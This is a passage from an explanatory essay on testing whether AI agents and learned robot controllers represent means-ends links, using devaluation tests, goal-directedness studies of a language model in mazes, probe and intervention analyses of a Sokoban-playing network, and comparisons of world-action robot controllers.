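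Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions, and that the earlier action depends on the animal having experienced the sugar as unpleasant. An experimenter who had tested only the earlier action, before the second taste, might have taken it for a habit. This suggests testing each of a robot's steps towards the charger separately, after the robot has directly encountered the changed outcome.

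### Testing the battery robot

An engineer could make four changes to the robot's surroundings. The predictions below assume that the planner uses its cameras to correct its stored entries. The trial-and-error robot keeps adjusting its scores until the engineer freezes them at the start of the test.

- **Disconnect the button.** The robot watches a person press it while the door stays shut.
- **Prop the door open**, in plain view of the robot.
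- **Offer a new tool.** The engineer removes the button and lets the robot watch a person open the door by pulling a cord.
- **Make charging pointless.** The engineer switches off the charger, carries the robot there and lets it dock in vain many times. The robot then returns to the button with its battery low.

| Change | Planner | Reflex rules | Cached values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button disconnected | Looks for another way in | Presses | Presses |
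| Door propped open | Drives through | Drives through | Drives through |
| Cord instead of button | Pulls the cord | Follows the wall | Pulls the cord only by chance |
| Charger switched off | Does not press | Presses, then drives to the charger | Presses, then drives to the charger |

Propping the door open is the easiest change to make, but it doesn't separate these three robots, because a robot can pass the test with just a rule or a score that distinguishes an open door from a closed one. Hiding the door round a corner would make the test harder, but mainly by requiring memory. A robot could remember that the door is open and head for it without any information about what the button does.

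The test with the dead charger works much like the one with the spoiled food. At the learning rate used earlier, and if each failed docking ends the attempt, 22 failures lower the score for docking from 1 to just under 0.1. But the robot has not been near the button during those failures, so the score for pressing it is still 0.81. The robot will therefore open the door and drive to the charger before the lower score has any effect. The planner can chain its entries together, so once it has deleted "docking raises the battery", it has no plan that requires pressing the button.

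A robot could pass this test without a world model in the usual sense. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that early devaluation studies changed only the rewards, and that a **successor representation** could explain their results as well as a model could. A robot with this representation stores how often it expects to reach each situation after an action, giving less weight to later visits, and stores the worth of each situation separately. For pressing, the entry for docking would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With docking worth 1, the product of the two is 0.81, the same as the cached value. If the worth of docking falls to 0.1, the product falls to 0.081 at once, and the robot passes the test.

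This robot has merged all the steps between pressing the button and docking into one number. If it watches a person press a dead button, it has no single entry to correct, so it would probably keep pressing until it had failed many times itself. To tell it apart from a planner, the engineer has to change whether pressing leads to docking without changing the value of charging.

The cord test is the hardest to pass through practice, because the robot hasn't practised with the cord. Unlike the other tests, it shows that the robot can learn a new link and use it, not that it already had one for the button. The large controller, which learned from recordings of many robots, may also have seen plenty of cords beside doors. The engineer could therefore hang up two cords and show the robot that the blue one opens the door and the red one switches on a light. A second copy of the controller would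 see the opposite pairing. Both copies watch somebody pull both cords, so copying the movement isn't enough to pick the right one. If each copy chooses the cord that opened the door in its own demonstration, it has almost certainly used what it saw about the effect.

These tests are needed for the large controller, since an engineer can read the planner's entries and the reflex rules directly. The large controller might behave like any of the three robots in the table, or like different ones on different days. The best tests are ones nobody has prepared the robot for, because an engineer who knew the tests in advance could add a reflex rule such as "after seeing a failed press, avoid the button", and the robot would pass without storing anything about the door.

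### Controls

A changed office may be harder for the robot to get around in, or strange enough to disrupt its vision. The comparison therefore needs a sham change that is equally difficult for the robot, such as disconnecting a light switch next to the button. Any other way in must also be about as easy to reach as the button was. The battery reading has to stay low throughout, because a robot with a full battery would stop pressing the button regardless of what it represented.

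Robots have a large advantage over rats because a trained robot can be copied exactly. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) note that experimenters can copy any trained AI system this way and compare it with a copy that missed the crucial experience. They recommend running both repeatedly, because a machine that chooses partly at random may act differently each time.

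They also distinguish between changes to a network's weights and changes to its *context*, the material it currently has as input. The distinction matters because the robot must not relearn during the test. Freezing the weights is enough to prevent this with the table of cached values. But if the large controller's input includes the last minute of video, it can adapt to a failed press even with its weights frozen, so only its first choice counts.

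The engineer must also check that the robot registered the change. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that psychologists have mistaken some people's deliberate actions for habits because they did not make this kind of check. In several earlier studies, participants ate a snack until they were full and then kept pressing a key to earn more of it, but some may still have wanted the snack, perhaps for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Far fewer of their 107 participants seemed to act from habit, and those who did tended to be the ones for whom the devaluation had worked less well.

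For the dead charger, the check could be to let the robot choose between it and a working charger, with both in view. If the robot shows no preference, its pressing is not evidence about whether it represents the link. The reflex robot would fail this check every time, because experience cannot change its rules.

Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing one, because an action can be insensitive to its outcome for many reasons. A cached value is also not quite the same as an animal's habit. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) mentions recent accounts in which habits grow stronger through repetition rather than through the model-free learning that produces cached values.

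### A key without a door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test similar to the propped-door test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a small maze written out as text and instructed it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The model could see the whole maze and chose one step at a time.

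Arghal and colleagues tested an agent in a maze where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, so the agent had to collect a key first. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and about 99 per cent of its moves were on a shortest route. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75 per cent went towards the key.

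The 75 per cent is less striking than it sounds. There were few such moves, since about 97 per cent of all moves were still optimal. Also, when the key lies diagonally from the agent, two of the four possible directions lead towards it, so random errors would go that way about half the time. The 17 per cent is easier to interpret, because an agent with a fixed tendency to fetch keys would have picked up the key in nearly every run, while a perfect planner would never have made a detour for it.

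Another maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in a matching maze without the key. With about 100 pairs of runs, that gap is roughly four runs and could easily be due to chance. The agent's preference for the route with the key is more convincing, provided that it would have split its runs about evenly without the key.

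Arghal and colleagues wrote the means-ends link into the prompt, including the rule that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door, so the experiment doesn't show that the agent learned the link from experience. But it shows that an agent can have a link available, use it without fail when it is needed, and still sometimes act as if it applied when it doesn't. A person may likewise reach for the light switch during a power cut while knowing that the power is off.

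Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the instructions competed with an association from the model's training text, where keys often mean progress in a game. The wording of the prompt might also have contributed, since it devotes a whole section to keys and doors, including a warning marked as important. One could separate these explanations by changing the prompt to say that a stone opens the door and keys do nothing. If the agent still went after keys, the association from training would be the better explanation.

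In other tests by Arghal and colleagues, the agent chose a best move 97 per cent of the time in mazes of 7 by 7 squares and 79 per cent of the time in mazes of 15 by 15, so the effect of enlarging a task could be mistaken for a loss of purpose. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference. When parts of the maze were out of sight, even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model in late 2025, doubled back needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The researchers left that version out of the main study because they could not separate lack of ability from lack of goal pursuit. An office robot whose charger is behind a door also has to navigate every day with part of its surroundings out of sight.

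### Few tests on robots

Devaluation tests on physical robots are hard to find. Engineers have more readily borrowed the distinction behind these tests, between habitual and goal-directed control. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026), for example, describes a navigation agent that uses both.

The robot in *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (2021) comes closer. It used four fixed cameras to find its way to one of two reward areas. It had learned to visit one area and then, if necessary, the other when it had no clue which was right. When the experimenters supplied the view it should expect at the goal, it planned a route straight there. This shows that the robot could use a newly specified goal. The experimenters had not made a familiar outcome worthless or cut the link between an action and its result,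 so the experiment doesn't show what the robot would do after either change.

The shortage of behavioural experiments on robots may be partly historical. When engineers wrote controllers by hand, they could read the code and did not need to infer what a robot represented from its behaviour, as researchers do with rats.

### Measuring goal pursuit in general

Researchers have also tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal without testing any particular link. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses two such measures. Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed that a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze scores lowest for wanting the cheese, and one that always takes the uniquely best turn scores highest.

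If we judge a system only by its performance, we can confuse unwillingness with inability. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a language model's abilities in controlled settings, calculate the best it could do with those abilities, and compare its behaviour with that. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's team found that the score differs from plain performance and generalises across tasks.

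Neither measure is meant to detect a means-ends link. Under ordinary conditions, the reflex robot would score about as well as the planner on both. Their scores would differ only after a change like those in the table, and the change would then contribute most to telling the robots apart.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that goal pursuit has no objective measure. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so how close the mouse comes to optimal behaviour can't show whether it is searching for cheese or wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero here, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze.

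Their objection about detail seems more serious. It is hard to tell whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Similarly, the battery robot might be pursuing contact with the charger or a full battery. Testing with the dead charger can separate those two goals, but there will always be finer distinctions that no test has covered. They also point out that agents respond to one another, which quickly makes the calculations unmanageable. A robot in a busy office, for example, might learn to wait by the door because people tend to open it.

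They conclude that a score measures how well a chosen formal model fits a system, and that researchers would do better to watch agents in realistic simulations. Comparing a robot with a copy of itself avoids part of this problem, because the engineer doesn't need to specify all of the robot's goals. But the engineer still has to decide what counts as the same means. A robot that presses a round button and ignores a square one might represent that round buttons open doors, or it might just have a habit of pressing round things.

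Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Alexis Bellot and colleagues (2025) that mismatches between an agent's internal model and its real surroundings, and shifts to unfamiliar conditions, strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Suppose an electrician disconnects the button overnight, and the robot presses it in the morning. The robot may be trying to charge and have an outdated belief about the button, or it may be pressing out of habit. Its training might even have rewarded the pressing itself. Showing the robot a failed press beforehand would help rule out the outdated belief, but only if the robot took in what it saw.

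## How can means-ends links be found inside a trained network?

When a robot presses a button that no longer works, its behaviour may not show whether it has an outdated belief about the button or just a habit of pressing it. An engineer with access to the robot's network can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the network runs. The engineer can test what these numbers stand for and how changing them affects what the robot does.

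### Reading and changing activations

A **linear probe** is a small classifier trained to predict one chosen fact from a layer's activations. For each possible answer, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It then outputs the answer with the highest total.

Suppose one layer of the large controller has only three activations, and an engineer wants to know whether they carry the fact that the door is open. She records them in thousands of situations, labels each situation "open" or "closed", and lets a program adjust the weights until the probe's answers match the labels. The weights come out as (2, −1, 0) for "open" and (−1, 1, 0) for "closed". If the activations are now (3, 1, 5), the totals are:

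- open: 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 5
- closed: −1 × 3 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 5 = −2

The probe outputs "open". If it is also right in new situations, the network contains information about whether the door is open, but may not use it. A network that processes camera images may encode the colour of the carpet even if the colour never affects a movement. The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the label. If people usually leave the door open in the morning, a "door" probe might be detecting daylight.

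Another risk is that the probe learns to detect a feature itself rather than reading it from the network. A large classifier could learn to recognise open doors from the camera image alone. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with an identical probe trained on the network's raw input.

The engineer can test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations, which is called an **intervention**. The weights for "open" form a list as long as the activations, so she can add them to the activations. With the door shut, the activations might be (0, 2, 5), which gives totals of −2 for "open" and 2 for "closed". Adding (2, −1, 0) changes the activations to (2, 1, 5) and the totals to 3 and −1. The probe's output is now "open", although the door is still shut. If the robot drives at the shut door, it probably uses what the probe reads. If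 it heads for the button as usual, it probably doesn't. Since any large disturbance might change what a robot does, she should also try adding random numbers of a similar size.

If the robot drove at the shut door, that would show only that it uses a representation of the present state. The reflex robot, which has no information about what buttons do, would also drive at the door if somebody changed its reading from "closed" to "open".

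### An agent that pushes boxes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board of 8 by 8 squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before this becomes obvious. The agent learned from reward over 250 million steps, without a separate world model, and then solved 97.3 per cent of new puzzles. Its network uses a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the board, and runs through all of them three times before each move.

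Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They guessed that this agent would attach its plans to squares of the board, and trained probes to read two things about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the game and, if so, in which direction it will be moving;
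- whether the agent will push a box off the square later in the game and, if so, in which direction the next one will go.

Both questions have five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never). A probe reads the 32 activations for a single square, so it needs 5 × 32 = 160 weights. The correct answers came from letting the agent finish the game and recording what it did.

The agent never visits most squares again, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score for a prediction is high only if the probe makes that prediction for most of the squares where it is correct and is seldom wrong when it does. For the four directions in which boxes would go, the probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Identical probes given only the board scored 0.31 for "right" and 0 for the other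 directions.

That comparison puts the board probe at a little disadvantage, because the contents of one square give almost no information about where a box will go. But when both kinds of probe also covered the eight neighbouring squares, the scores were about 0.93 for the network and 0.41 for the board. The network had evidently computed information that a simple reading of the nearby squares could not provide.

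Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores a list of future moves, such as "left in three steps". Probes with 10,240 weights, which read a whole layer, predicted these moves only slightly better than probes that read the board. The agent's plan therefore seems to resemble arrows drawn on a map more than a list of directions.

### How the arrows appear

The decoded arrows change as the network runs. In Bush and colleagues' examples, chains of arrows grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. In one puzzle, the arrows first led a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. The arrows then shifted to a longer route that left the corridor clear.

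The researchers also added or removed walls during a game. When a new wall cut off a planned route, the arrows changed to go round it. When a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, the arrows switched to the shortcut in three of the five examples shown. Bush and colleagues suspect that the agent sometimes treats a route as finished and stops looking for a better one. These are hand-picked cases in specially built puzzles, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

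In other tests, the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of a game, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. Over those passes, the arrows became better predictions of what the agent went on to do. With the pause, the agent also solved more of the harder puzzles.

The most telling puzzles had a target at the entrance to a corridor, with a box beside it. Pushing that box onto the target earned a quick reward but stopped the agent from entering the corridor to reach another box at the far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the puzzles without extra thinking time. It needed two thinking steps to do as well with corridors of 10 squares, and three with corridors of 14. In the longest corridors, the decoded arrows grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's plan for the first box changed only once they reached the entrance, which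 may explain why it needed more steps.

### Forcing the long way round

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector at the squares along the short route on every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent took it. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the whole puzzle by the long route.

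| Layer | Long walk, probe vectors | Long walk, random vectors | Long push, probe vectors | Long push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 80.6 per cent for boxes at the third layer is the strongest result, because random vectors hardly ever had the same effect there. The 98.8 per cent for walking is higher, but its control is less reassuring. Bush and colleagues tried five sets of random vectors, whose success rates averaged 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Some sets must therefore have worked quite often, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it.

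Leaving out the "never" vectors also lowered the success rate much more for walking than for pushing. Much of the effect on walking may therefore come from closing the short route, after which the agent found the long one by itself. A planner would do the same, but this differs from writing a new plan into the network.

In further puzzles with blocked corridors, the agent never succeeded without extra thinking time. With the right vectors at the entrance, it could solve them without that time. This makes it less likely that the interventions only confuse the agent, since confusion would rarely help it solve a puzzle.

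### A plan or a forecast of habit?

One could reasonably worry that the arrows only forecast what the agent will do, because the labels used to train the probes record what it later did and not what it considered doing. A commuter's brain may well contain something from which a scientist could predict that she will turn left at the church, even if she turns left out of habit.

The interventions rule out a forecast that nothing uses, since changing one would not change the agent's route. They do not rule out that the arrows steer the agent along a route that no process evaluated. The corridor puzzles are evidence against this. In the examples with the longest corridors, the agent first plans to push the box onto the near target and later changes its plan. Across the whole set, the thinking time it needs to solve the puzzles increases with the length of the corridor. This would be expected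 of a search that has to travel the length of the corridor, but not of a habit triggered by the sight of a box beside a target.

Even if the arrows are a plan, they are not yet a means-ends link. "The next box on this square will go right" predicts the result of what the agent is going to do, whereas a world model also covers actions the agent won't take. It also isn't possible to train a probe to read the fact that pushing a box to the right moves it to the right, because a probe needs examples of more than one answer, and in Sokoban the answer is always the same. A fact that never varies would most naturally be stored in the network's fixed connection weights.

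### The link in the weights

Researchers at FAR.AI trained a network of the same design and made it public. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a representation of the network's plan that predicts actions about 50 steps ahead and influences them. They also found that the agent often walks in circles at the start of a puzzle. Training encouraged this behaviour, which gives the network more time to compute before the agent does anything irreversible.

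In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the 32 channels in each layer of the network one by one. A channel is a set of activations with one value per square. In many channels, a high value means that the agent will push a box from that square in a particular direction, so these channels can be read without a probe.

The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as carrying the plan. Erasing what these channels retained from one step to the next lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 plan channels chosen at random, and erasing what those retained lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

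Next they looked at the weights that connect one channel to another. Each time the network runs a layer, it recomputes a square's values partly from those of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A high value for "push right" on one square raises the value for "push right" on the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other weights work backwards from the targets in the same way.

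In a simplified case, a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 5. The network first marks "push right" on square 1, where the box is, and on square 4, next to the target. The forward weights then mark square 2, the backward weights mark square 3, and the route is complete. A wall on square 3 produces a negative value, which the same weights carry back along the row until the route fades and another can replace it. If two routes leave the box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression in one puzzle, both routes stayed active.

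Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model, which seems right because the weights record where a box ends up after a push, and the network uses that record to build its plans. This is a means-ends link, though nobody gave the network a world model. The researchers found similar weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

The network evaluates its plans less thoroughly than a planner designed by an engineer might, and it doesn't appear to compare the lengths of finished routes. It usually picks short routes because they connect first, and the researchers could use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

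Taufeeque and colleagues also found a weakness in probes. They tried to change the agent's next move at 10,000 points in ordinary games. Changing the channels for box movements worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, and adding a probe's vectors worked in 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Both are low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. The researchers explain that a probe also gives weight to channels that only vary with the plan, so its vector changes things that have no effect. The near-perfect success in the specially built walking puzzles is therefore a poor guide to how well probe vectors steer such an agent in general.

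### Do interventions assume what they are meant to show?

Richens and colleagues, whose theorem recovers a model from an agent's choices alone, object in a footnote to a common test for world models, in which researchers change an agent's inner representation of the world and conclude that it has a world model if it adapts sensibly. They say this test "risks circular reasoning", because an agent that adapts sensibly to any such change must already have a causal model of its world.

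The objection applies more to the conclusion than to the experiment. Many interventions fail, so a successful one shows something the researchers had not assumed, that the agent's behaviour depends on the activations they changed. The reasoning becomes circular when somebody concludes that the agent must have a model of causes and effects because it responded as an agent with such a model would. This doesn't follow, because the reflex robot also drives at a shut door after a change to its reading, without such a model.

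Bush and colleagues mainly claim that the arrows influence behaviour as a plan would, and their interventions support that without assuming a causal model. They also suggest that the agent has an implicit model of its surroundings, and the footnote's caution is fair for that claim. The study of the weights gives better support for an implicit model, because the researchers could see what the network computes from "push right" on a given square. They still relied on interventions to check their channel labels, but not to establish where a push moves a box.

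Richens and colleagues also point out that with a trained probe, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. This is only a small worry for the Sokoban results, because the probe has 160 weights and was compared with one that reads the board, and reading single channels removes the worry. The problem is more serious for larger networks.

### A language model's map of a maze

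Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in text mazes with keys and doors, and also looked for maps and plans in its activations. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning, and again just before it gave its move.

To recover a map, the researchers used a probe to predict what was on a square from the activations and the square's coordinates. In 11 by 11 mazes, a linear probe was right for 39.1 per cent of squares, and a non-linear probe with an extra layer of 1,024 units was right for 75.7 per cent. The recovered maps were blurred, with several neighbouring squares labelled as the goal. But even in 15 by 15 mazes, the best guess for the position of the goal or the agent was on average less than two squares off.

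The researchers conclude that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, but the gap in accuracy between the probes is weak evidence for this. If a linear probe takes the coordinates as part of its input, it can only divide the maze into one connected region for each type of square. Walls and open squares alternate all over a maze, so this probe would fail however the model encoded them. The non-linear probe has millions of weights and could be computing part of the maze's layout itself.

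After the written reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from about 75 to 60 per cent. A decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. For longer plans, the best decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases before the reasoning and did worse afterwards. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the maze to the choice of the next step.

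The decoder's 7.3 per cent is far above random guessing, which would get five moves right only about once in a thousand tries. But routes often run straight for several squares, and a decoder that had learned only this would also beat random guessing. The researchers guarded against a decoder that solves the maze by itself. They made the decoder predict all ten moves at once, without building on its own earlier answers, and found that a larger decoder did no better overall than a smaller one.

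They also used the recovered maps to study the model's mistakes. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the recovered one, which fits the idea that the model acts sensibly on an inaccurate map. But some wrong moves would also be right in a map with its goal misplaced at random, so the 58 per cent needs to be compared with the figure for such maps.

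There is no evidence yet that the model uses these maps to choose its moves. The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a maze where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before its answer. This doesn't show that the model uses the map, because replacing everything it has computed from a maze is not very different from showing it another maze.

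### From puzzle boards to robots

Sokoban suits this kind of research unusually well. The agent sees the whole board, the rules never change, and every action has a definite result. The network has a set of activations for each square, so researchers knew where to look for information about it. They also had a good idea of what to look for, since the boxes and targets are obvious starting points for a search. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and, more tentatively, in a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

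A robot's network may have no such layout. Bush and colleagues expect that researchers would have to probe whole layers of the networks that control simulated robot bodies, and they accept that some networks may not represent things linearly. A robot's actions can also have effects farther away. In Sokoban, a push moves a box to the next square, which suits a network that computes each square from its neighbours. But a button can open a door ten metres away, and nothing in the layout of a camera image connects the two.

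Still, the Sokoban work suggests how an engineer could look for the button's effect in the large controller. She would need test offices that look the same, with a button that opens the door in half of them and switches on a light somewhere else in the other half. The robot would watch a person press the button, and she would record the activations only after the door had closed or the light had gone off. A probe that can distinguish the two kinds of office must be reading something the robot retained from the demonstration, because the current camera images match.

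She would then add the vector for "opens the door" in an office where the button controls the light. If the robot uses this information as a means-ends link, it should press the button when its battery is low and leave it alone when its battery is full. If it presses the button in both cases, the vector has probably just triggered a pressing movement.

This would find only links that the robot picks up from what it has recently seen. If every button in its training opened a door, the link might be in the weights, as it is in the Sokoban network, and the engineer would have to reverse-engineer the network to find it. Doing that for the Sokoban network took a great deal of manual work, even though it has only 96 channels.

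### Does "explicit" fit a plan that no one designed?

An item is explicitly represented if one can read, reuse and edit it by itself, regardless of who put it there. A channel can therefore explicitly represent "push right" even though no engineer chose that meaning. The same applies to the items a program produces when it compiles rules for a robot, which nobody wrote by hand either.

The Sokoban agent's plan is explicit by this test, because researchers can read it from single channels and changing those channels changes the route. The network uses the arrows to choose its next move and to settle conflicts between routes, and probably also to estimate how well the game is going. The arrows emerged from training, and they meet most of Kirsh's requirements for an explicit symbol, since each has a definite place and takes hardly any work to read.

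The link between a push and its result is a less clear case. The network reuses it for every box on every square, in both directions, and also to abandon routes that run into walls. Researchers can read the link after a lot of analysis, and can edit it crudely. Taufeeque and colleagues made the relevant weights 1.4 times as strong, which enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle.

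Changing the link's content would be much harder. Suppose a new rule made every box slide until it hit something. In a planner, a programmer would rewrite the entry for pushing. In the network, many separate sets of weights across three layers encode the fact that a box moves one square, so someone would have to find them all and change them consistently, or train the agent again. The agent can't make the change during a game either, because its weights are fixed by then. The link is therefore more than an implicit representation that only an outside observer could use, but it can't be revised as easily as the planner's entry, which matters most when somebody replaces a button with a lever.

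## What do present-day learned robot controllers represent?

The Sokoban agent learned where pushes send boxes by earning rewards for solving puzzles. The large controller in the office building learned by copying recordings of robots doing their jobs. A network that learns by copying needs to learn less about the effects of its actions, because whoever made the recordings had already worked those out.

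### How a vision-language-action model is built

Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then train it further on demonstrations to output the movements an expert made, given the camera images and instruction from each demonstration.

Some robot controllers output movements as tokens, the fragments of words that a vision-language network reads and writes. The developers of OpenVLA and pi-0-FAST, two widely used controllers, took a small set of rarely used tokens and made each one stand for a piece of movement (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). Other controllers have a second network, called an action expert, that produces the movements. In pi-0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, the vision-language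 part has about 3 billion adjustable numbers and the action expert has 300 million. Many controllers output a chunk of several movements before they take in a new camera image.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out how the action experts of pi-0.5 and of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 learn. The training program takes a recorded movement *x*₁ and some random noise *x*₀, and mixes them in a proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

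mixture = (1 − *t*)*x*₀ + *t* *x*₁

The action expert receives the mixture, the value of *t*, and what the vision-language part has computed from the images and the instruction. It has to output *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the recorded movement. Suppose the recorded movement is 4 centimetres forward, the noise is −2 and *t* is 0.5. The mixture is then 1 and the correct output is 6. If the action expert outputs 5, its squared error is 1, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. On the robot, the action expert starts from pure noise and repeatedly changes it by a small step in the direction it outputs, until the result is a movement.

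This error doesn't depend on what the movement achieved. If a recording shows the robot pressing the button and the door opening, the network reduces its error by reproducing the press. The open door matters only as part of the next image, where the network has to reproduce the next movement. The makers can therefore leave out any statement that the button opens the door, just as the compiled rules left it out, because the expert's recorded choices already reflect that fact.

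The earlier training on images and text may not fill the gap. *World Pilot* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues that this training can't teach a network how actions change a scene, because pairs of images and text are static. This seems slightly too strong, since plenty of text mentions buttons that open doors. But a network that can complete a sentence about buttons may not connect that sentence with the movements of its arm.

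New camera images can also change the robot's next action without any change to its weights. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. A controller that has learned to reach for cups standing on tables may then try again, much as Herbert's reflexes would have, without having predicted that the first attempt would work.

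### Three ways to add a forecast

Engineers who want a robot to take account of how a scene will change can train it to predict future observations as well as actions, which makes it a **world-action model**. Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, sort these models into three kinds:

- A *joint* model, such as Cosmos Policy, produces the future and the movements together.
- A *sequential* model, such as LingBot-VA, imagines the future first and then works out movements from it. Beside the button, it might imagine an open door before it moves its arm.
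- An *auxiliary* model, such as FastWAM or VLA-JEPA, predicts the future only in training, where the extra task is meant to improve what the network learns. On the robot it outputs movements without an explicit forecast.

A forecast of this kind is more limited than a world model, which predicts the result of any action it is given. A joint model outputs one future and one chunk of movements, both fitting the instruction. It could forecast an open door because recordings of successful errands contain open doors, and it might produce the same forecast even if something prevented the press. Mai and colleagues distinguish world-action models from systems such as LeWorldModel, which predict the results of several candidate actions and then choose one. Those systems are planners in the sense used here, although they learned their models from data.

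Researchers can also add a forecast to an existing controller. Lin and colleagues' system, World Pilot, uses a world-action model to give a vision-language-action model a compressed description of how the scene will change and a rough suggestion for the movement. They report that the description still helped when it came from a video model without further training on actions. So at least some of the benefit seems to come from information about how scenes tend to change, which doesn't require a model of what the robot's own actions do.

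### Seven controllers on the same tasks

Mai and colleagues compared three ordinary vision-language-action models with four world-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. They gave each controller except LingBot-VA 50 attempts at every task, or 2,000 attempts across four suites. LingBot-VA's makers had released a version only for the suite with the longest tasks, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

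Besides success, the researchers measured how far the objects that the robot should have left alone ended up from where they had started.

| Controller | Kind | Success (%) | Displacement of wrong objects | Median seconds per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | Joint | 98.0 | 0.011 | 0.96 |
| LingBot-VA (one suite) | Sequential | 98.0 | 0.157 | 4.70 |
| FastWAM | Auxiliary | 95.3 | 0.212 | 1.42 |
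| VLA-JEPA | Auxiliary | 97.1 | 0.030 | 1.59 |
| pi-0 | No forecast | 66.9 | 0.225 | 0.19 |
| pi-0.5 | No forecast | 96.6 | 0.211 | 0.10 |
| X-VLA | No forecast | 95.8 | 0.220 | 0.33 |

Apart from pi-0, the controllers succeeded about equally often, but pi-0.5 moved the wrong objects about 19 times as far as Cosmos Policy did. If the figures are in metres, as positions in such simulators usually are, pi-0.5 moved them about 21 centimetres and Cosmos Policy about 1.

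Mai and colleagues take the results as support for predicting the future while the robot is at work, but the table supports this only partly. FastWAM and VLA-JEPA both learn to predict the future during training and stop making explicit forecasts afterward. FastWAM gained nothing on this measure, yet VLA-JEPA disturbed the wrong objects very little. The controllers also differ in size, design and training data, any of which could affect how carefully they move.

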